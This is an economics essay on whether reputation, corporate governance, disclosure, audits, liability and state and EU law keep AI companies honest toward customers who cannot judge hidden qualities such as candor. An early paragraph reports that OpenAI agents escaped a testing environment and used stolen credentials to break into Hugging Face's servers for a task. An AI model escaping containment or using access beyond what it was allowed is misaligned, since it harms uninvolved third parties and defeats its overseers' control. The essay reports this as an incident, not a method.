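Some people will pay to protect others, just as some shoppers pay more for eggs from well-treated hens. But a criminal who wants help with hacking will look for the system with the weakest safeguards. An honest biologist may do the same after a more cautious chatbot has refused several harmless questions about viruses, because she sees the refusals but not the attacks that safeguards prevent. Even well-informed customers can therefore push companies toward weaker safeguards.

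Much of the danger may also come from models that companies use internally before selling them, or never sell at all. Anthropic's August report argues that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. The test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it as a buyer, and OpenAI's customers could respond only after the company told them about it.

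## Do reputation and corporate structure keep AI sellers honest?

A customer who learns late of a company's misconduct can still switch to another seller. The risk of losing her may keep the company honest even when no court or regulator is monitoring it.

### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is strong enough to keep sellers honest. They assume that managers care only about money and that no court will enforce a promise about quality. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but anyone who gets a bad product tells everyone else, and nobody trusts that seller again.

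Even this may not keep sellers honest. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, a seller has no future profit to lose, so it does better to cheat once and move to another trade. It stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost to earn a lasting profit that cheating would end. Klein and Leffler compare the extra customers pay to "protection money."

Suppose customers' trust earns a company an extra $100 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that income is worth $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion today. If the company is certain to be caught, it will therefore cheat only when it can gain more than $2 billion before customers leave.

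New firms cannot compete the extra profit away by cutting prices, because customers who understand the argument will distrust a seller whose price is too low. Firms instead compete by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as an expensive sign. Advertising can therefore reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the seller has something to lose.

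AI companies fit this account well in several ways. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that investors are expected to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it goes public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion. Cash therefore makes up less than 10 percent of the expected valuation, and most of the rest depends on future business. Klein and Leffler also find that the problem is milder when customers buy often and when sales are growing, and chatbot subscribers can leave every month. Customers' anger can change a company's mind quickly, as when OpenAI promised within about a day to bring back GPT-4o.

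But buyers in this model always discover bad quality after one purchase, which makes it an experience quality. Buyers of advice may never discover that their adviser is biased.

Suppose the same company can save money every year by cheating, and that customers have some chance each year of finding out, after which they all leave. Each year of cheating then risks the $2 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected loss is $200 million, so cheating pays if it saves more than that.

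| Chance of discovery each year | Cheating pays if it saves more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion a year |
| 10% | $200 million a year |
| 1% | $20 million a year |
| 0.1% | $2 million a year |

A valuable reputation can keep a seller honest even when the chance of being caught is fairly low, but not when it is negligible. Anyone who raises that chance gives every seller a stronger motive to be honest. Testers, journalists and employees do much of this work, which is one reason the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 matter even to customers who are unaware of them.

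The calculation also assumes that the company cares about the distant future. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a seller will close, no price will keep it honest in its last period, and buyers who foresee this won't trust it earlier either. No AI company has announced a closing date, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that thinks the next few years will decide the contest may give less weight to what customers will think of it in ten years. If it discounted future profits at 50 percent a year instead of 5, the $100 million a year would be worth $200 million, and every figure in the table would fall by 90 percent.

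### What customers did after the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, customers had an unusually clear reason to choose between two AI companies. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and on February 27 it lost its Pentagon contract. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports.

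Many customers reacted at once. On the Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to data from the tracking firm Sensor Tower cited by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store, up from 124th a month earlier, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60 percent in two days.

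Some of these shifts faded quickly and others did not:

| Measure | At its height | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads in the United States | Claude ahead of ChatGPT, March 1–5 | ChatGPT ahead every day into June, by less than before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States | About three times the average, March 9–15 | Below that peak |
| Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites | 3.6% in the third week of March, up from 0.92% in January | 2.66% in April |

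Claude led in downloads for less than a week, but in April its share of website visits was still nearly three times what it had been in January. The figures for downloads and mid-March uninstalls come from Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower publication, and those for website visits come from TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026).

The number of consumers paying for Claude also kept growing after the spike in March. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes card payments by about 28 million American consumers. Among them, the number who paid for Claude grew by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May.

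The dispute does not explain all of this. New subscriptions grew especially fast between January and February, mostly before Anthropic lost the contract, and Hwang reports that analysts also credited the company's Super Bowl advertisement. ChatGPT was already losing market share. Nolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that its share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026. Google took no stand, but its Gemini gained users in the same months, helped by its place on Android phones.

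OpenAI didn't lose much either. In the first days after the deal, ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily users in the United States than in the previous week, and in May it passed a billion monthly users worldwide. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business.

A loss that small would greatly weaken the threat in Klein and Leffler's model. If discovery cost the company 2 percent of its extra profit instead of all of it, cheating with a 10 percent chance of discovery would be profitable once it saved more than $4 million a year, rather than $200 million. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had not cheated its customers, who might react much more strongly if it had.

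Relative to their size, Anthropic gained far more than OpenAI lost. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so if one in a hundred of them had moved to Claude, ChatGPT's audience would have barely shrunk while Claude's grew by 60 percent. I think the best part of the case for market discipline is that a small company can gain a great deal by winning the customers who care most, even if losing them does little harm to the largest company.

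### When the warning covers the whole industry

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. If customers respond to safety as they did to the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic should have lost some business as a result.

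Its revenue figures cannot show whether it did. Growth slowed to 45 percent over the third quarter, but only the last three weeks of that quarter followed the resignation. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the company's models being weaker than its rivals' and to customers' worries about how long it keeps their data. Those worries suggest that some buyers do care about a quality they cannot see, once a company's terms reveal it.

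A customer who took Coxon's warning seriously would also have had trouble acting on it. In February, people who disliked OpenAI's decision could move to a company that had made the opposite one. But Coxon accused AI labs in general of gambling with people's lives, and a customer who believes this has no obvious company to switch to. The customer could give up AI, but Apptopia (2026), a firm that tracks app use, finds that almost no heavy users stop from one month to the next.

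### What people say they would pay

Condemning a company is much easier than leaving it. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 percent on the day after the Pentagon deal, while its number of users barely fell. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, that figure included people who had only shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website.

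Experiments on privacy have found a similar gap between what people say and what they choose. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. The offer of a pizza made students more willing to give real addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

How much people will pay for privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that did not, and let them swap. About half of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those given the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Asking people in a survey how much extra they would pay for a private or safe chatbot may therefore reveal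 little about what they would do with the one already on their phone.

These experiments were not about AI, and their shoppers had an easier choice than AI customers do because they knew which card was the private one. A chatbot customer willing to pay $2 more a month for safety must first find out which chatbot is safer.

In November 2026, Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) reported that Claude's app had 8 percent as many users as ChatGPT's but took in about 22 percent as much money, or 2.7 times as much per user. People's willingness to pay for trust could explain the difference, but so could Claude's particular popularity with professionals, who have reasons to pay for any good tool. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to offer people the same model under different companies' names, or under different promises, and vary the price.

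### Good conduct and good models

The customers who switched in February were reacting to news of how a company behaved toward the Pentagon. They did not learn from it whether the company's model gave candid answers or secretly favored anyone. They may not even have understood the company's behavior well, since Axios reports that OpenAI's deal had limits similar to those Anthropic had demanded.

Conduct can still be a clue to hidden quality. A company that publicly gives up money for a principle may be more likely to spend money on candor that nobody will notice. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*), and the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic, which put other business at risk. A company that cared only about short-term profits might not have refused.

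But the refusal also won customers, and a company that expected this might have refused for the publicity. The more reliably customers reward such gestures, the less we can infer from them about a company's motives. Good conduct in one matter also doesn't guarantee good results in another. Later that year, Claude made more errors than ChatGPT in the test on voting logistics.

Buyers might also infer too much from a company's clash with the government. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its most powerful models over a disputed "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Next Web suggests that this clash, like the one in February, helped Claude with consumers, but its card data end in mid-May, before the order. If the clash did help, customers were rewarding Anthropic during a dispute over whether its safeguards worked.

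### Buying from someone who gains less by cheating

Reputation makes cheating more costly. A buyer who doubts that anyone will catch the seller can instead look for one with less to gain.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this idea in 1980 to explain why nonprofit organizations exist. When buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, an ordinary contract does not protect them, a problem he called contract failure. A woman who pays for her father's nursing home does not see how the staff treat him at night, and he may be unable to tell her. Someone who gives money to feed people abroad is even less able to check what it bought.

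A nonprofit may earn a profit, but the law forbids it to distribute the profit to the people who control it. If a commercial nursing home saves $1 million by cutting its night staff, its owner can keep the money. The director of a nonprofit home has to leave the money in the organization, and so has less reason to make the cut. This protection does not depend on anyone noticing the missing staff, so it is well suited to credence qualities.

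The director may still reward himself with a higher salary or a grander office, or may care more about the home's growth than its residents. He also has less personal reason than an owner to control costs and, since he can't keep future profits either, may worry less about losing customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which can pay profits to shareholders but must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. A separate body oversees each company and is supposed to protect that purpose.

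Anthropic's is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned sale of shares to the public, divides power and profit among several kinds of stock:

| Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven co-founders' joint company | 50.1% on other matters, including the remaining directors | None from this special share |
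| Buyers of ordinary shares | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| Employees, through a special class | Certain limited matters | None from this class |

The trust comes closest to Hansmann's idea. Its trustees choose most of the board, and the filing describes them as financially disinterested. In October one of the five trustee seats was empty, and the others were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

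The co-founders, who run the company day to day, do gain from its profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the expected valuation, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $21 billion, and the fifth they keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the motive to cheat customers, but $4 billion is still a large incentive, and a founder who wants to give generously also wants the shares to be valuable.

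The structure protects the company from shareholder pressure to spend less on safety, because public shareholders could not outvote the founders. But if the founders themselves wanted to spend less on safety, shareholders could not outvote them either, and the public would have to rely on the trust.

The trust's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, not the interests of subscribers. It might insist on a safeguard that protects strangers but that customers would not pay for, which concern for reputation is unlikely to produce. It has less obvious reason to check whether Claude flatters its users.

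OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial arm to raise money. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors and received about 26 percent of the company's stock. The Foundation meets Hansmann's condition because it cannot pay its profits to the people who run it, but it has more money for its charitable work when the company earns more. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. At the time of the reorganization, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors.

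OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power may be hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without those employees.

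### Who can read the charter?

A subscriber who can't judge a chatbot's candor is unlikely to be better at judging a corporate structure with five classes of stock. She may see the words "public benefit" and trust the company more than she should. In Hansmann's theory, buyers need to understand only one simple rule, that nobody can take the profits, but neither company offers them a rule that simple.

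Lawyers and journalists can read a charter for her, however, and this is its biggest difference from a model. A charter is a fixed text of limited length that applies to all customers alike, so one careful reader can inform millions of people. Anthropic's filing appeared on October 26, and within two days Reuters, Fortune and several independent writers had explained who controls the company.

Mowshowitz and KSL found things about Anthropic's governance that a customer would want to know. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company while they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. KSL reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that the company is using the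 exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

Experts can read only what a company publishes. Earlier that October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the company's charter, pointed out that the agreement governing the trust and a separate voting agreement were not public. The voting agreement might have required the trust to choose directors in certain ways. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had noted that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. How much protection the trust offers depends on details like these.

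Even a complete set of documents would show only who can choose the directors. Candid answers to customers depend on whether the trustees pick directors who care about candor, whether those directors learn of a problem in time, and whether the staff know how to train it out of the model. Lawyers can judge the first of these fairly well, but the last is a technical question that the company itself may be unable to answer.

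## Do disclosure, certification and liability make up for what buyers cannot see?

Customers would not need anyone to read a charter for them if AI companies had good reason to prove the quality of their products. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of the best cars withdraw because they cannot prove that their cars are good. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what happens when sellers can prove quality.

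### Why silence should expose a bad seller

Suppose five companies sell chatbots that are worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 a month to customers who cannot tell them apart. If no company proves its quality, customers will pay the average, $3. The company with the $5 chatbot can charge $2 more by proving its quality. The remaining four are then worth $2.50 on average, so the company with the $4 chatbot also gains by proving its quality. The same then applies to the $3 chatbot and the $2 one. Only the company with the $1 chatbot has nothing to gain from disclosure, and customers can infer its quality because it is the only one that hasn't disclosed it.

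Economists call this unraveling. It asks little of customers, who don't have to test anything and need only distrust a seller that keeps quiet. It also requires no law except one against lying. But it depends on several assumptions that AI products often break:

- Proof costs nothing. If it cost $1.20, the company with the $3 chatbot would keep only $1.80 after proving its quality. It could get $2 by staying silent along with the two worst companies, so customers would be unable to tell those three apart.
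- Sellers know their own quality and can prove it. A company can prove its model's score on an exam, but it cannot yet prove that the model has no hidden loyalty.
- Customers expect the worst of a silent seller. A subscriber who has never heard of a test for flattery will not wonder why a company hasn't published its score.
- Quality has only one dimension. A company that can choose among hundreds of benchmarks may publish the ten on which it does best, and look open.

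In real markets, only some sellers voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell, according to evidence that Erlei and colleagues review in their paper on a simulated market for AI systems. Makers of healthy food tend to label it voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't, so compulsory labels shift demand. When diners could easily see hygiene grades, restaurants improved their practices and those with better grades gained customers. Public report cards on health care also changed what providers did and whom patients chose, but they gave providers a reason to avoid patients who were likely to do badly. An AI company could similarly respond to a published error rate by training its model to refuse hard questions.

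Most of this evidence comes from experience goods, which are comparatively simple to regulate. An inspector can see that a kitchen is dirty, and a diner can understand a letter grade in the window. Grading an AI system's accuracy might work in much the same way, but its loyalty would be far harder to grade.

### An experiment with accuracy scores

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people make good use of such information. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a mark on someone's skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants earned a small payment for every correct decision.

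Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Similarly, a real model may do well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere. A final group also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good systems with certainty.

The researchers expected people to be right on their own about 55 percent of the time. The table shows how often an AI system would be right if a participant picked one at random from all ten, or only from those with a high accuracy score.

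| Bad systems among the ten | Picked from all ten | Picked from those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

People who saw the accuracy score chose better systems, though they did not hand over more decisions. The improvement offset a doubling of the number of bad systems from three to six out of ten. When nine of the ten were bad, the score no longer raised earnings significantly. In that case, participants without full information still handed over about a third of their decisions, although even a system with a high score was usually wrong.

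The 30 people with full information faced nine bad systems and one good one. When they used AI, they almost always chose the good system, but they let AI make only about 58 percent of their decisions and so earned roughly a fifth less than they could have. They may have overrated their own judgment, distrusted AI or wanted to stay in control.

That result is better for market discipline than it looks, because sellers respond to which system people choose, and these people chose the right one. Their reluctance to use it cost them money and would have reduced the good seller's sales, but it did not lead them to choose bad sellers.

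Disclosure had some advantages in the experiment that it lacks in real markets. The researchers made sure the scores were accurate, and participants learned after every decision whether it had been right. The researchers also fixed the systems' quality in advance, so the experiment cannot show whether labels lead sellers to improve their systems.

Labels seem to matter most when a product is worse than people expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. When the adviser was right only 20 percent of the time and nobody told them so, they did worse than they had on their own. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. When the adviser was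 right 60 percent of the time, disclosing this made no difference, because it was about as good as they had assumed.

The unraveling argument is weaker if customers already assume that an AI system is good. The seller of a good system then gains little by proving its quality, while the seller of a bad one has a strong reason not to disclose it. Disclosure would have to be compulsory to cover the products that customers most need to know about.

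### When too few customers understand the certificate

A company also has to decide whether to build a reliable model in the first place. Zhang and colleagues model this decision for two rival firms. A firm that upgrades to a more reliable model can get a truthful certificate for it, but only some customers understand the certificate. The others notice only that the better model is slower and costs more.

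An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose there are a million customers and the following holds:

- The better model's reliability is worth $1 to each customer, but its slowness costs them 10 cents.
- It costs the firm an extra 20 cents per customer to run and $0.1 million to build. The certificate is free.
- Customers also prefer one firm or the other for reasons such as a familiar interface, and the most attached would pay up to $1 extra for their favorite.

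If neither firm upgrades, each charges $1, serves half the market and earns $0.5 million. Suppose one firm upgrades and a share *s* of customers understand its certificate. Once both firms adjust their prices, the upgraded firm makes (2.7 + *s*)/3 dollars on each customer and serves (2.7 + *s*)/6 of the market. Its profit, in millions of dollars, is therefore (2.7 + *s*)²/18 − 0.1.

| | Its price | Its share of customers | Its profit |
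|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm upgrades | $1.00 | 50% | $0.50 million |
| One upgrades, and 20% understand the certificate | $1.17 | 48% | $0.37 million |
| One upgrades, and 80% understand the certificate | $1.37 | 58% | $0.58 million |

Upgrading is profitable only if at least 59 percent of customers understand the certificate. If only 20 percent do, both firms keep the less reliable model, although a single upgrade would make customers and firms together about $0.24 million better off. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It arises because customers who don't understand the certificate would benefit from fewer errors but won't pay for the improvement.

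At 80 percent, the rival earns $0.40 million if it upgrades too, compared with $0.35 million if it keeps its old model. Both firms therefore sell the better model, and each earns less than the $0.50 million it made when neither had upgraded. So the companies may collectively prefer that customers never learn to read certificates, even though each would like its own certificate to impress them.

The model also shows why certification, minimum standards and liability are not interchangeable.

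Certification works only through customers' choices, so a certificate that most people ignore has no effect. Simpler certificates that make models easy to compare can raise the share of customers who understand them above 59 percent.

A minimum standard bans the less reliable model, so customers no longer have to judge reliability themselves. In the example, this makes firms and customers together $0.5 million better off, because everyone gets the reliable model. But the same rule would do harm where errors matter little. If people used the model only for brainstorming and valued reliability at 30 cents instead of $1, the standard would cost $0.2 million more than it was worth. Zhang and colleagues therefore favor standards for particular uses, such as medicine and legal research.

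Liability makes errors expensive for the company, so customers don't have to judge the model before they buy it. Even when only 20 percent of customers understand certificates, one of the two firms will upgrade if the less reliable model would cost it about 39 cents more per customer in damages, and both will at about 42 cents. But the company pays nothing for harm that customers can't prove. If reliability is worth $1 because it prevents $1 of harm, and customers can prove only a tenth of that harm, courts would have to award almost four times the harm in each proven case to get even one firm to upgrade.

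Zhang and colleagues suggest combining these tools, for example by reducing liability for companies that pass an audit. Audit quality would then matter even more, because a lenient auditor could both mislead customers and weaken their claims in court. The model, however, assumes that every certificate is true.

### Who pays the certifier?

The simplest aid for a customer is a grade, which anyone can take in within seconds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The companies don't pay for the grades, but the panel relies mostly on what the companies publish or choose to tell it, and it doesn't grade the answers their chatbots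 give.

Labels, like grades, leave the decision to the customer. They usually come from the seller, as do model cards, the documents in which companies describe their models. Erlei and colleagues list Apple's privacy labels among the tools that are meant to inform customers but often fail in practice, because sellers report selectively or the details are too much for customers to take in.

A certificate from an outside auditor should be more reliable than a label from the seller, but in most industries the seller chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client to one who doesn't.

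This happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then ran a two-year experiment. 3ie, an organization that promotes evaluations of development programs, gives its design: of 473 plants, 233 got a new system and the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made several changes:

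1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors got a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show which mattered most. The random checks would be the hardest to copy for AI. An agency can measure a chimney's smoke again, but it cannot easily confirm an auditor's finding that a model has no hidden aims.

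Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the threat of collapse had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen would have risked losing that income by objecting. Enron's fraud also came to light once the company had to announce large losses and correct its accounts. A hidden bias in an AI model might never come to light in that way, so the auditor who missed or ignored it might never be exposed.

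*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protections that other kinds of auditing already use, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. But many of the people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them. The paper suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

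Customers could also pay for tests themselves. A consumer magazine funded by subscriptions has little reason to please manufacturers. But readers share its findings with people who haven't paid, so it can afford fewer tests than all the people who use the findings would together be willing to fund. Governments can solve that problem by paying for tests out of taxes.

### Liability and insurance

Liability restored trade in the 2011 laboratory market, where software made undertreatment impossible. Real courts depend on someone bringing a case.

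After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot wrote that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

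Moffatt's case was unusually easy to prove. The airline's refusal had exposed the error, a screenshot recorded the chatbot's answer, and the airline's own website contradicted it. Someone who follows slanted advice about pensions may have none of this evidence.

The ruling also gives businesses that put chatbots on their websites a reason to insist on accuracy, even where their customers can't tell whether the answers are right.

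The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. A directive it adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as losses from bad investment advice.

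Liability also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability could keep useful products off the market, discourage new competitors and lead models to refuse reasonable requests. It can also be hard to tell whether the model or the user was at fault. And no company can pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

Insurance can make companies pay for expected harm before it happens. Suppose an insurer expects claims of $2 a year per customer from one chatbot and 20 cents from its rival. If its premiums reflect that difference, the company with the riskier chatbot pays $1.80 more per customer each year, even if no customer can tell the two apart. An insurer has a stronger motive than a certifier to judge the risk correctly, because it loses its own money when it is wrong. If it published its premiums, customers could also use them to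 compare the chatbots' risks.

But harm that nobody notices produces no claims, so an insurer has no reason to charge more for a chatbot that subtly flatters its users. Insurers also find AI hard to price because a fault in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of businesses at once, whereas a fire usually destroys one shop at a time. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG, asked regulators for permission to exclude claims about AI from some policies. Others have begun to sell cover for AI errors, often after testing the system.

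### What American states require

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed similar laws about the most powerful AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them. Their strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

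| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

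All three laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk to life. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the strictest rules cover.

The laws of California and New York mainly require companies to inform people, who then judge for themselves. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models. Few subscribers will read a safety framework, but journalists, researchers and large business buyers can, and a company that breaks its published promises risks a fine.

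The information also covers only part of what customers need to know. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that misleads patients one at a time, or secretly favors a sponsor, falls outside that definition.

The Illinois law goes further by requiring an auditor to check what companies report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on companies' own documents. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass, so passing would not show that its models were safe.

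Under the rules for auditors, each company chooses and pays its own, as in the old system in Gujarat. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) forbids the company to make the payment depend on the result, and forbids the company and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other. That rules out the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor will still want the company to hire it again next year. Few developers are large enough to need an audit, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a large part of its business.

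The amendment gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can stop them from copying it or taking notes. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but it can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. The state's regulators also receive a redacted copy. The company must explain its redactions as far as it safely can, so readers will know roughly what kind of information is missing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer who learns of a violation from an audit cannot sue under it.

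It is also unclear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents the objection that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins explain that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or not be independent enough.

Other states are trying to create a profession of AI auditors. In September 2026 California passed one law that sets criteria for organizations that verify AI and another that requires a public register of AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). But the register is not required until January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits are due. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

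The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they would add a separate state system while national and international standards were still taking shape. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden similarly describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A company that has to comply with several states' laws will spend more on lawyers without necessarily making its models safer.

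OpenAI supported both California laws. A large company may sincerely want such rules, but it can also afford to comply more easily than a small rival. In the three states with safety laws, the revenue threshold reduces much of this disadvantage for small companies by sparing them the most expensive duties.

A weak audit may also do harm if it makes people too confident. Suppose a certified model makes half as many dangerous errors per answer as an uncertified one, but people ask it three times as many questions about their health because of the certificate. They will then receive 50% more dangerous errors.

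### Europe's timetable

The European Union's AI Act does more to replace the buyer's judgment. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law bans, among them harmful manipulation and deception by AI. Customers cannot choose such products even if they want to. The law also sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These requirements protect applicants and students, who are subject to the software's decisions but did not choose it.

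Other parts of the Act are meant to inform people, such as the rule that companies must tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. In the British experiment on political persuasion, such a notice made no difference unless it also revealed what the chatbot was trying to do.

Much of the Act does not yet apply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which a researcher updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

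| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
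| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws already cover |

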